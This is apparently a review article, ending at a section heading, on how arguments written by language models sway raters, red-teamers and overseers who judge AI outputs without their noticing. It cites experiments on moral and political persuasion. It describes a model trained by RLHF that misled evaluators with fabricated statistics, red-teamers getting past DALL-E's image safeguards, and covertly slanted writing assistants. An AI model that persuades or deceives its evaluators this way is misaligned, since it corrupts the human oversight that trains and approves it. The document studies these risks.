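# Unnoticed influence of model-written arguments on the people who judge AI outputs

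## What is unnoticed influence, and why does it matter who is being influenced?

People sometimes change their minds after reading arguments written by language models. Unnoticed influence is a change in judgment that a text causes but the reader denies or underestimates. It matters for AI safety because developers train, test and approve AI systems partly based on the judgments of people who have just read those systems' outputs.

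Developers pay raters to label, score or compare AI outputs. A rater might have three minutes to judge a model's output that picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for it. The screen also shows the question, the passage and both answers. The rater reads the argument, approves the answer and later says that the argument made no difference, because the answer was plainly right.

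Apart from that closing remark, the set-up comes from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). One of the real evaluators approved a wrong answer about open-access journals that came with fabricated statistics, and commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." That evaluator knew the argument had influenced their judgment and missed only that its evidence was false. The rater in the invented ending is in a worse position, because someone who thinks an argument didn't influence them has no reason to go back and check it.

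### Who judges AI outputs, and where the verdicts go

Raters mostly choose between two outputs. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they commonly use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which does not allow ties, and then reduced each answer to A or B before training on it. Developers usually buy these judgments from data companies in weekly batches and can spend millions of dollars on them.

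The public knows little about who the raters are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later chatbots, and screened them largely for agreement with its own researchers. About half of the contractors were in Southeast Asia. The paper found no comparable information for GPT-4.

A red-teamer tries to make an AI system misbehave and judges what it does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the red-teamer records the exchange, assigns a risk level, such as low, medium or high, and notes how they arrived at it. After red-teamers working on the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got past the safeguards against sexual imagery, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Red-teamers' prompts also become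 starting points for automated tests. *Reality Check* (2025) lists go/no-go decisions about deployment among the things red teaming is supposed to inform.

A lot therefore depends on the individual red-teamer's judgment, which has little to support it. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no agreed assessment criteria, and most red-teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in legal, ethical or sociocultural matters. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models improve, people need more knowledge to judge correctly how risky an output is.

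Overseers are the people responsible for deciding whether a system's output or behaviour is acceptable. They include programmers who approve an AI agent's change to a codebase and executives who approve a launch. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

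Overseers work largely from other people's verdicts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations and consultation with internal and external experts among the sources for the company's risk assessments. Outside evaluators' input contributes to Anthropic's decisions about risk and launch, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If a model's fluent explanation reassures a red-teamer, who then rates the risk "low", the overseer receives that rating, perhaps with reasoning that sounds like the red-teamer's own.

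The three roles overlap in practice. The crowd workers Anthropic engages through data platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

### How approval becomes training

The rater's verdict has the most mechanical afterlife of the three, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method has three steps.

1. People compare outputs. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
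2. A reward model learns their preferences. This is a second model, which developers train on the recorded choices until it can predict which of two outputs people would approve of.
3. The language model trains against the reward model. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Coyne (2026) counts four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, because developers who have several verdicts on one output must merge them before training the reward model on them.

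The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model. Each output gets a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula uses only which output the rater chose, so a choice made because the answer was right affects the scores in the same way as one made because the answer was well argued.

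Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: whether an output is correct, whether people approve of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. RLHF raises the score, but it raises correctness only to the extent that people approve of correct outputs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval rose while correctness barely increased.

Mistaken verdicts can also be hard to detect in the reward models trained on them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a share of the raters' choices in a public dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, too little to raise concern. Reversing the 30% of choices where the two outputs scored closest nearly destroyed the signal. A persuasive passage presumably also has the best chance of swaying a rater on these close calls, though Wu did not test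 that.

It is uncertain how much today's models still depend on human raters. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Another part uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI systems now supply many of the preference judgments that people used to make. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but their mix of human and AI preference data is not public.

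The harm unnoticed influence would do depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. Coyne distinguishes verdicts that extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, verdicts that serve as evidence about some fact, and verdicts that carry authority because the raters represent the public. A sound argument might well improve a verdict that serves as evidence. But a verdict meant to represent the public may lose most of its authority if the system being judged wrote the arguments that settled it.

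### Source, slant and effect

Being "unaware" of an AI system's influence can mean not knowing that an AI system wrote the text (the *source*), not noticing that the text favoured one side (the *slant*), or not noticing that one's own judgment moved (the *effect*). Only unawareness of the effect is unnoticed influence in the full sense, yet experiments often measure awareness of the source or slant.

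People who judge AI outputs almost always know that a model wrote the text, because knowing this is part of their job. We therefore learn little about them from experiments that hide a text's origin, and more from those that disclose it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites earlier work in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their influence, even among participants who believed the label.

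People's awareness of a model's slant can also differ from their awareness of its effect on them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) gave participants a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side of an issue, then asked separately about the assistant's slant and its influence on them. Participants who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice its slant. 30% of them did, although more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. But they were less likely to think the assistant had affected them. About 20% thought so, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it.

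Even that last question, which asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my argument", was about the text the participant was writing and not directly about their opinion. A person could truthfully say that their argument was their own even if their opinion had changed.

There is a similar gap in the opening case. The rater denied that the *argument* made a difference, and that may be true. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), bare recommendations influenced people, and adding reasons made no statistically detectable difference. A rater can be unmoved by the model's reasoning but still mistakenly believe they would have chosen the same answer without seeing the model's choice.

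People who notice an influence don't always resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants who rated their own expertise low reported more influence, and their behaviour also showed more of it. This suggests that self-reports are not entirely uninformative, since these participants were partly aware of the influence.

### Measuring influence without asking anyone

If people's reports about themselves are in doubt, a researcher needs a measure that doesn't rely on them. One option is to compare raters' opinions before and after they read an argument, but raters often have no earlier opinion to compare. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, raters tend to construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. When they set aside the least consistent raters in existing datasets, the majority's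 verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. For judgments like these, it is more useful to ask what the same person would have said after reading something else.

Nobody can observe that for one individual. Random assignment makes it observable for groups. Suppose 200 raters judge the same AI answer. A coin toss sends 100 of them to a version with an argument for the answer and 100 to a version with an argument against it. In the first group 64 approve the answer; in the second, 42 do. Chance decided who read what, so the groups should have been alike beforehand apart from random variation, and the 22-point gap estimates the effect of the arguments. (With groups this small the estimate is rough: the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 36 points.)

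Suppose the researcher then asks whether they would have given the same verdict with no argument at all, and 160 of the 200 say yes. Those 160 people need not be deceiving themselves. A gap of 22 points could arise if 22 in every hundred people gave whichever verdict their argument supported. Each of them would have leaned one way without an argument, and on average the argument they read would match that leaning about half the time. The arguments would then have changed around 22 of the 200 verdicts, which is fewer than the 40 people who admitted to a change.

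A sharper test compares the verdicts that people in each group say they would have given without the argument. If people could subtract the argument's effect, the two groups would report nearly the same approval rate for that case. If they instead reported 60% and 44%, 16 points of the 22-point gap would remain, and that remainder is the unnoticed influence. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) made this comparison with advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, after 80% of participants had said the advice had not changed their verdict.

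The method measures an average, so it cannot identify which raters were influenced, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Using opposite arguments also produces a larger gap than comparing one argument with none, and doesn't show which of the two had the effect. Adding a third group that reads neither argument would show this, but would require more participants.

Self-reports can also overstate influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to give after discussing a donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants rated the chatbots more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. A researcher relying only on these ratings would have concluded that the chatbots had more influence.

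### What a judge's assurance is worth

A statement is evidence only to the extent that people would make it less often if it were false. Suppose 90% of the judges a text didn't influence say "it didn't affect me", and 80% of the judges it did influence say the same. Someone who thought there was a 25% chance that a particular judge had been influenced should lower that to about 23% after hearing the denial. The judge may be sincere, but the denial is weak evidence of independence because influenced and uninfluenced judges give it at almost the same rate.

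A detailed reason for the verdict may not add much. Wu gave 50 people an ordinary rating task in which they read two AI responses and picked the better one. Four times per person, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They caught 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised its "specific and accurate information".

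This experiment shows raters giving fluent reasons for verdicts they never reached. It does not measure influence by a text, because it did not use arguments to persuade participants. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and let it pass (40% showed some sign of awareness).

Besides taking raters' word, developers can use two common checks that Coyne describes, which measure whether raters agree with each other and with labels that the designers supply. A text that pushes every rater in the same direction will raise the agreement among them. The designers' labels will expose the raters' error only if the same text did not mislead the designers, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can make the same mistake as the raters they hired.

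## Do model-written arguments change moral judgments?

Model-written arguments change moral judgments, at least in the minutes after people read them. It is less clear how long the change lasts, and whether the argument or the recommendation alone causes it.

### The trolley experiment

This line of research began in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when Krügel and colleagues asked the chatbot whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They phrased the question in several ways and opened a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side for their experiment.

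Each participant read one of the six answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". They assigned the dilemma, answer and stated source at random.

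ChatGPT's advice reversed the majority judgment in the bridge dilemma. 63% of participants thought pushing the stranger was right when the advice favoured the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it opposed it. The advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma (p < 0.001).

Most participants (80%) said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but only 67% said the same of the other participants. Most (79%) also considered themselves more ethical than the others. The verdicts they said they would have given without advice still differed depending on which advice they had read. For ChatGPT's advice, this difference was not detectably smaller than the difference in their actual verdicts.

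Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. They registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results, but it could still exaggerate the effect. Someone who later assumed that the advice had matched their own verdict would be excluded if they had rejected the advice but kept if they had followed it. However, the rule also removed people who had barely read the answer. Paid raters presumably read more carefully, so the 41% may be a better guide to them than the full sample.

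The experiment by Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, compared advice with no advice in a Japanese version that used text from GPT-4. Of the 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice for or against diverting the trolley shifted judgments in the direction of the advice. Advice about pushing the stranger made no detectable difference (p = 0.306), although Krügel and colleagues had found their most striking result in that dilemma.

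Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change judgments driven by negative emotion, or that Japanese participants may resist it more. The attention check could also explain part of the discrepancy, because Ikeda analysed all participants. If the 41% who passed Krügel and colleagues' check shifted by 38 points and nobody else shifted, the gap across their whole sample would have been about 16 points, which is much easier to miss with Ikeda's groups of roughly 110 people.

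### Argument or recommendation?

A model's answer usually contains both a recommendation and reasons for it. In May 2023 the same team ran a follow-up to separate their effects, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They took one of the original answers on each side and, for some participants, deleted the reasoning. After the same attention check, 1,269 people remained. The table gives the share who thought pushing the stranger was right.

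| Experiment | Stated source | Reasons given? | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| Original | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Follow-up | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Follow-up | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

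Adding reasons did not detectably make participants more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice. The advice was slightly more influential without reasons, though that difference could easily be chance. Participants did notice the reasons, rating the advice 3.95 for plausibility with them and 3.29 without, on a scale from 0 to 6.

The researchers think that moral dilemmas are uncomfortable, so people welcome any advice that settles them and find a justification afterwards. They point out that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than others rated the same advice from a moral advisor, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. They may have been making up for that lower authority, but they may also have expected little from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

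Another reason not to conclude that arguments have no effect is that the main argument on each side of the trolley problem is short and obvious. Someone who reads "you should push him" can work out that five lives outweigh one, so readers may think of the argument even when it has been deleted from the text.

Everyday dilemmas are a better test. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants received a language model's recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. This suggests that people check the reasoning for obvious faults and otherwise follow the recommendation. If raters do the same, an argument without obvious faults would be enough to get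 a wrong answer accepted, and a better argument would make little difference.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached a different result. Their experiment with 165 people in Russia adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which a unanimous group gives wrong answers and the researcher watches whether a participant goes along. Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, and on 12 of them the answers they heard went against common moral norms. One group heard six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Two other groups heard recordings of a robotic voice presented as an AI system, which gave one group bare answers and the other answers with a sentence or two of justification. The justified answers produced 0.80 standard deviations more conformity than the bare ones, and about as much as the actors' answers did.

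It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the paper's description of its conformity measure may be garbled. The paper measures the distance between each participant's answers and "predicted" answers, which it says come from a control group that nobody tried to influence, and counts a *smaller* distance as more conformity. Taken literally, this means the people who conformed most were those who answered most like uninfluenced people. As described, the result cannot outweigh the two experiments in which reasons had no additional effect.

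Venerina and colleagues also compared people's spoken answers with the ones they entered privately. In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, against 2.6% in the group that heard the AI system's reasons. People apparently went along with other humans in public but kept their own opinions. Since spoken and private answers rarely differed in the AI group, any influence the AI system had would have reached people's private verdicts, which are the kind that raters give. The figure would also be low if the AI system had no influence. One participant in the AI group admitted to "something of a hint" from the AI but felt that "the authorship was mine".

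### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Krügel and colleagues concluded that telling people the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference. That is right for the switch dilemma, but the table suggests that disclosure somewhat reduced the advice's influence in the bridge dilemma. When the advice included reasons, the gap was 17 points smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral advisor in the original experiment and 14 points smaller in the follow-up. The original difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the similar result in the follow-up makes chance a less likely explanation. Most of the effect remained despite disclosure.

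Other studies also find that people trust an AI adviser less than a human one but are influenced by it almost as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more, but tended to move towards the AI system's advice, especially when that advice appealed to moral rules. Landes and colleagues found that people rated a human adviser more trustworthy but followed a language model's advice just as readily.

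In another of their experiments, some participants first saw the model give inappropriate, tangential advice, but its later advice was no less persuasive. This suggests that raters may not become wary of a model after catching its mistakes, although the participants had far less experience with the model than a professional rater would.

### Arguing against a judgment already made

People sometimes reverse a moral judgment they have already stated after reading a model-written argument against it. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants rated the sacrifice in the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played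 a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument, which GPT-4o had written beforehand. Participants read the counterargument aloud and gave a second rating. This time, 32% crossed to the opposite side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma.

Older people reversed their verdicts somewhat more often than younger people (39% and 41%, against 23% and 32%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Age is also hard to separate from experience, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group.

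People who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, as were people with little confidence in their first answer to the switch dilemma. General trust in AI did not predict reversals. Ikeda similarly found that people who habitually worry about making wrong decisions reported more changes of mind, and that trust in AI made no difference. Ikeda counted only the changes that people reported, whereas Tamura and colleagues observed them directly. Together the two results suggest that the danger for raters is in hard cases, even if they distrust AI.

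The 32% and 37% figures probably overstate persuasion. Tamura and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without seeing an argument, and some people change their answers without one. Someone wavering between 3 and 4 on the scale can reverse their verdict by moving a single point. Because the argument always opposed the first answer, every such reversal counted as persuasion. The experimenter's reminder may also have sounded like a correction. A dissertation by Wolff offers some evidence that opposing advice does have an effect. People's decisions became substantially less stable when advice contradicted their first choice, and AI and human advice had comparable effects.

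### Five-minute conversations and the regression problem

The same difficulty affects a bolder claim by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), who report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that talking to a chatbot for five minutes shifted moral judgments for at least two weeks.

Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral each of eight acts was on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot, speaking aloud while it replied in text, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

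The researchers instructed the persuasive chatbot to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

Unfortunately, ratings can move this way without any persuasion. A rating reflects a person's settled opinion plus some momentary noise, such as mood or a hasty reading. The highest ratings are disproportionately those that noise happened to push up, so they tend to be lower the second time. The lowest ratings tend to be higher. This is regression to the mean. If the average and spread of the ratings stay the same, the expected second rating is

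average + *r* × (first rating − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose the average is 6 and *r* is 0.5. A group that began at 7.5 would then be expected to score 6.75, and a group that began at 3.2 would be expected to score 4.6. These are close to the two-week results, although the value of *r* is only an illustration.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the ratings from the neutral conversations into those above 5 and those below 5. Neither group changed detectably over the five minutes, while ratings in the persuasive conversations did, so regression alone probably doesn't explain the immediate shift. But someone who has just had a neutral conversation about cats can easily remember and repeat their earlier rating, whereas someone who has spent five minutes discussing the act might reconsider it even if the chatbot had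 been impartial. A neutral conversation about the same act would have separated the effect of persuasion from the effect of rethinking.

The check is less convincing for the two-week result. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high ratings from the neutral conversations fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings from the persuasive conversations held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions was shrinking. To show a lasting effect, they needed to compare the change from the *first* rating to the follow-up in both conditions, among people who started at similar levels. They did not report this comparison.

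Their overall index of persuasion does not correct for regression to the mean. It counts any move in the chatbot's intended direction as positive in the persuasive conversations, but in the neutral ones it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Regression therefore adds up in the persuasive condition and largely cancels out in the neutral one.

The sample was also small, with only 26 people in the main analysis of stricter judgments, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The only evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is that they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The experiment is decent evidence of an immediate shift, but it doesn't settle whether any of that shift remained after two weeks.

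### Chatbots with a moral theory

Researchers can avoid the regression problem by randomly assigning participants to a direction of persuasion, since any regression should then affect both groups alike. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did this with two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason deontologically, from moral rules such as not using people as a means, and the other to reason as a utilitarian, from the overall consequences.

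Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with their chatbot and gave their own verdict on each. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater good, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten the act is not worth it even by its consequences, and both theories reject it. The researchers used these answers to estimate two separate inclinations with a method called process dissociation:

- The utilitarian score *U* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm is not worth it, minus the share they reject when it is.
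- The deontological score *D* is the share they reject when the harm is worth it, divided by 1 − *U*.

If someone rejects nine of the ten acts that are not worth it and five of the ten that are, their *U* is 0.4 and their *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. This person pays attention to consequences but is also strongly averse to doing harm. A single count of "utilitarian" answers would not show both tendencies.

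In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and answered alone again two weeks after that. The paper rescaled the scores so that one point is roughly the standard deviation between people. The deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination from −0.23 to 0.60. Two weeks later the score was 0.37, so 72% of the increase remained. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination from −0.24 to 0.60, and 81% of that increase remained.

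Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which seems generous for deontological inclination. The gap between the two groups on that measure shrank from 0.90 to 0.52, and this is the fairer comparison because participants were randomly assigned to the groups. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their verdict on a case without having adopted the principle behind it.

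A second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, included a group that used no chatbot. It confirmed the immediate shifts, which were about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations relative to that group. Participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The deontological chatbot had raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. This suggests that the influence spread to new questions, but the estimate is indirect. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, not to a score, so those with high scores may have opposed the policies anyway. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable indirect effect on any policy.

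### Size, direction and duration

The immediate effects range from undetectable, in Ikeda's bridge dilemma, to gaps of 38 to 54 points for advice that people knew came from ChatGPT. These gaps compare people given opposite advice, so the effect of advice in one direction would be smaller, perhaps about half. The dilemmas also have no agreed answer, and the participants had nothing at stake, which probably made them easier to sway than people who can check a claim. The results therefore apply more directly to raters who judge whether an output is harmful or fair than to raters who check whether a calculation is right.

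Much of this text came from older models, such as the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and GPT-4o. Today's models write better arguments, but that may make little difference if people's judgments shift mainly because of the recommendation itself.

Advice can move people towards or away from the sacrifice, and towards stricter or more lenient judgments, though not always equally easily. Ikeda also asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice to choose the man made people more likely to choose him, while advice to choose the woman had little effect. The overall effect also depends on how consistent a model's advice is. ChatGPT's contradictory answers in 2022 would have pushed different users in different directions, so some of the influence would have cancelled out. A model that always leans towards one side, like those in Lyu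 and colleagues' experiments, would push everyone who judges it towards that side.

The best evidence of a lasting effect is Lyu and colleagues' two-week follow-up of people who had exchanged around 50 messages with a chatbot. The effect of a single short argument may well wear off sooner. This hardly matters for ratings, because the developer records the verdict within minutes of the rater reading the argument, and training uses it even if the rater later changes their mind.

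## Do model-written arguments change political opinions?

Text from language models changes political opinions as well as moral judgments. Slanted writing assistants have a modest effect, and most people who use them say they were not influenced. Chatbots that openly argue for a policy can shift opinions by ten points or more on a 100-point scale, but researchers have rarely asked the people who were persuaded whether they noticed the influence.

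### A writing assistant with hidden instructions

Research on writing assistants and political opinion builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, a study in which most participants did not notice their assistant's slant. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which continued their text whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

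The researchers gave the assistant an opinion through instructions that participants could not see, without retraining GPT-3. Before passing a participant's text to the model, their software inserted a request to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. GPT-3 still tended to agree with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the software repeated the request just before the latest sentence. As a result, GPT-3 supported the intended side in 86% of the complete sentences it suggested.

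Participants with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in their posts that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some were probably saving effort, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, less than half as much as the posts did.

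Participants then said whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view noticed its slant. The statement about influence refers to an effect on "my argument" in the paper's results, but on "my thinking and argument" in its description of the survey. If participants saw the longer version, those who disagreed with it were denying an effect on their thinking as well as on their posts.

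A less prominent result may be more relevant to unnoticed influence. The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, so that nobody would feel committed to an earlier answer. Using the assistant shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. People's memories of their old opinions had apparently changed along with their opinions. The researchers mention this only as a flaw in a control variable and do not say which groups they compared, so the result is only suggestive.

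### Larger experiments on more divisive topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the methods in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions. Everyone then took a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

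People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. A list making the same case had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by getting them to write its views themselves. That is plausible, but the suggestions also appeared just as people were deciding what to say next, whereas people can skim a list and forget it.

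About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that merely seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to change people's views. However, participants were randomly assigned the assistant but chose whether to accept its suggestions, so this subgroup may not be comparable to the unaided writers. If committed supporters of testing had plenty to say and ignored the suggestions, while undecided people accepted them, the people who accepted nothing would favour testing more than the average unaided writer, even if the assistant had influenced nobody.

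The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened here, the people who accepted no suggestions would include unusually many opponents of testing, and comparing them with all unaided writers would understate the assistant's effect. A better method is to compare each person's opinion with their own earlier opinion.

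The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while those of unaided writers did not change. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, opinions again shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

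In this design, the assistant's side depended on the topic rather than on the participant's first answer, which avoids the regression problem in Teng and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Participants were also unlikely to remember their exact answers from weeks earlier. Neither experiment tested whether the new opinions lasted.

The results on awareness resembled the earlier ones. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

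### How writing could change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci suggested three possible mechanisms to Dolan. For example, someone lukewarm about standardised tests might accept a suggested sentence about how tests help talented children from poor families stand out.

- **Cognitive dissonance.** The writer feels uncomfortable about having defended tests without believing in them, and reduces the discomfort by reporting a more favourable opinion.
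- **Self-perception.** The writer has no firm opinion, looks back at the essay and infers, "I must be in favour of tests."
- **Biased scanning.** Writing the essay brings reasons for testing to mind, so those reasons are the easiest to recall when the survey asks for an opinion.

Dissonance and self-perception require that people wrote something slanted. Biased scanning could work even if they only read the suggestions, so it fits best with the shift among people who accepted none of them. But those people may have written the assistant's ideas in their own words, and the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the mechanisms.

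For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Suggestions tended to arrive before people had worked out what they thought. "I'm not in my head thinking," one participant said. "I'm reading." Participants asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what to say.

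Participants found it easy to agree with suggestions, even ones that didn't fit what they had planned to write. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Rejected suggestions also affected what people wrote, since some argued against a point that they might not otherwise have raised.

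Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The critical assistant's suggestions often mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people who used it wrote more about those topics than unaided writers did. The more often a topic appeared in the suggestions, the more people wrote about it, even when the researchers accounted for text taken directly from the suggestions. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster, which suggests that they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions.

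This may explain why people deny being influenced. When asked whether the assistant had affected their writing, one participant said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Although people could reject any sentence, they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. The interviews can't show how common this reasoning is, and some participants did recognise during the replay that they had drifted from their original position.

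People may accept a distortion even after they recognise it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought writers were more opinionated when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of the distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Other readers found AI-assisted writing more persuasive when it distorted more. A red-teamer who drafts a report with an assistant could therefore pass the assistant's slant on to an overseer who never used it.

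### Chatbots that argue for a position

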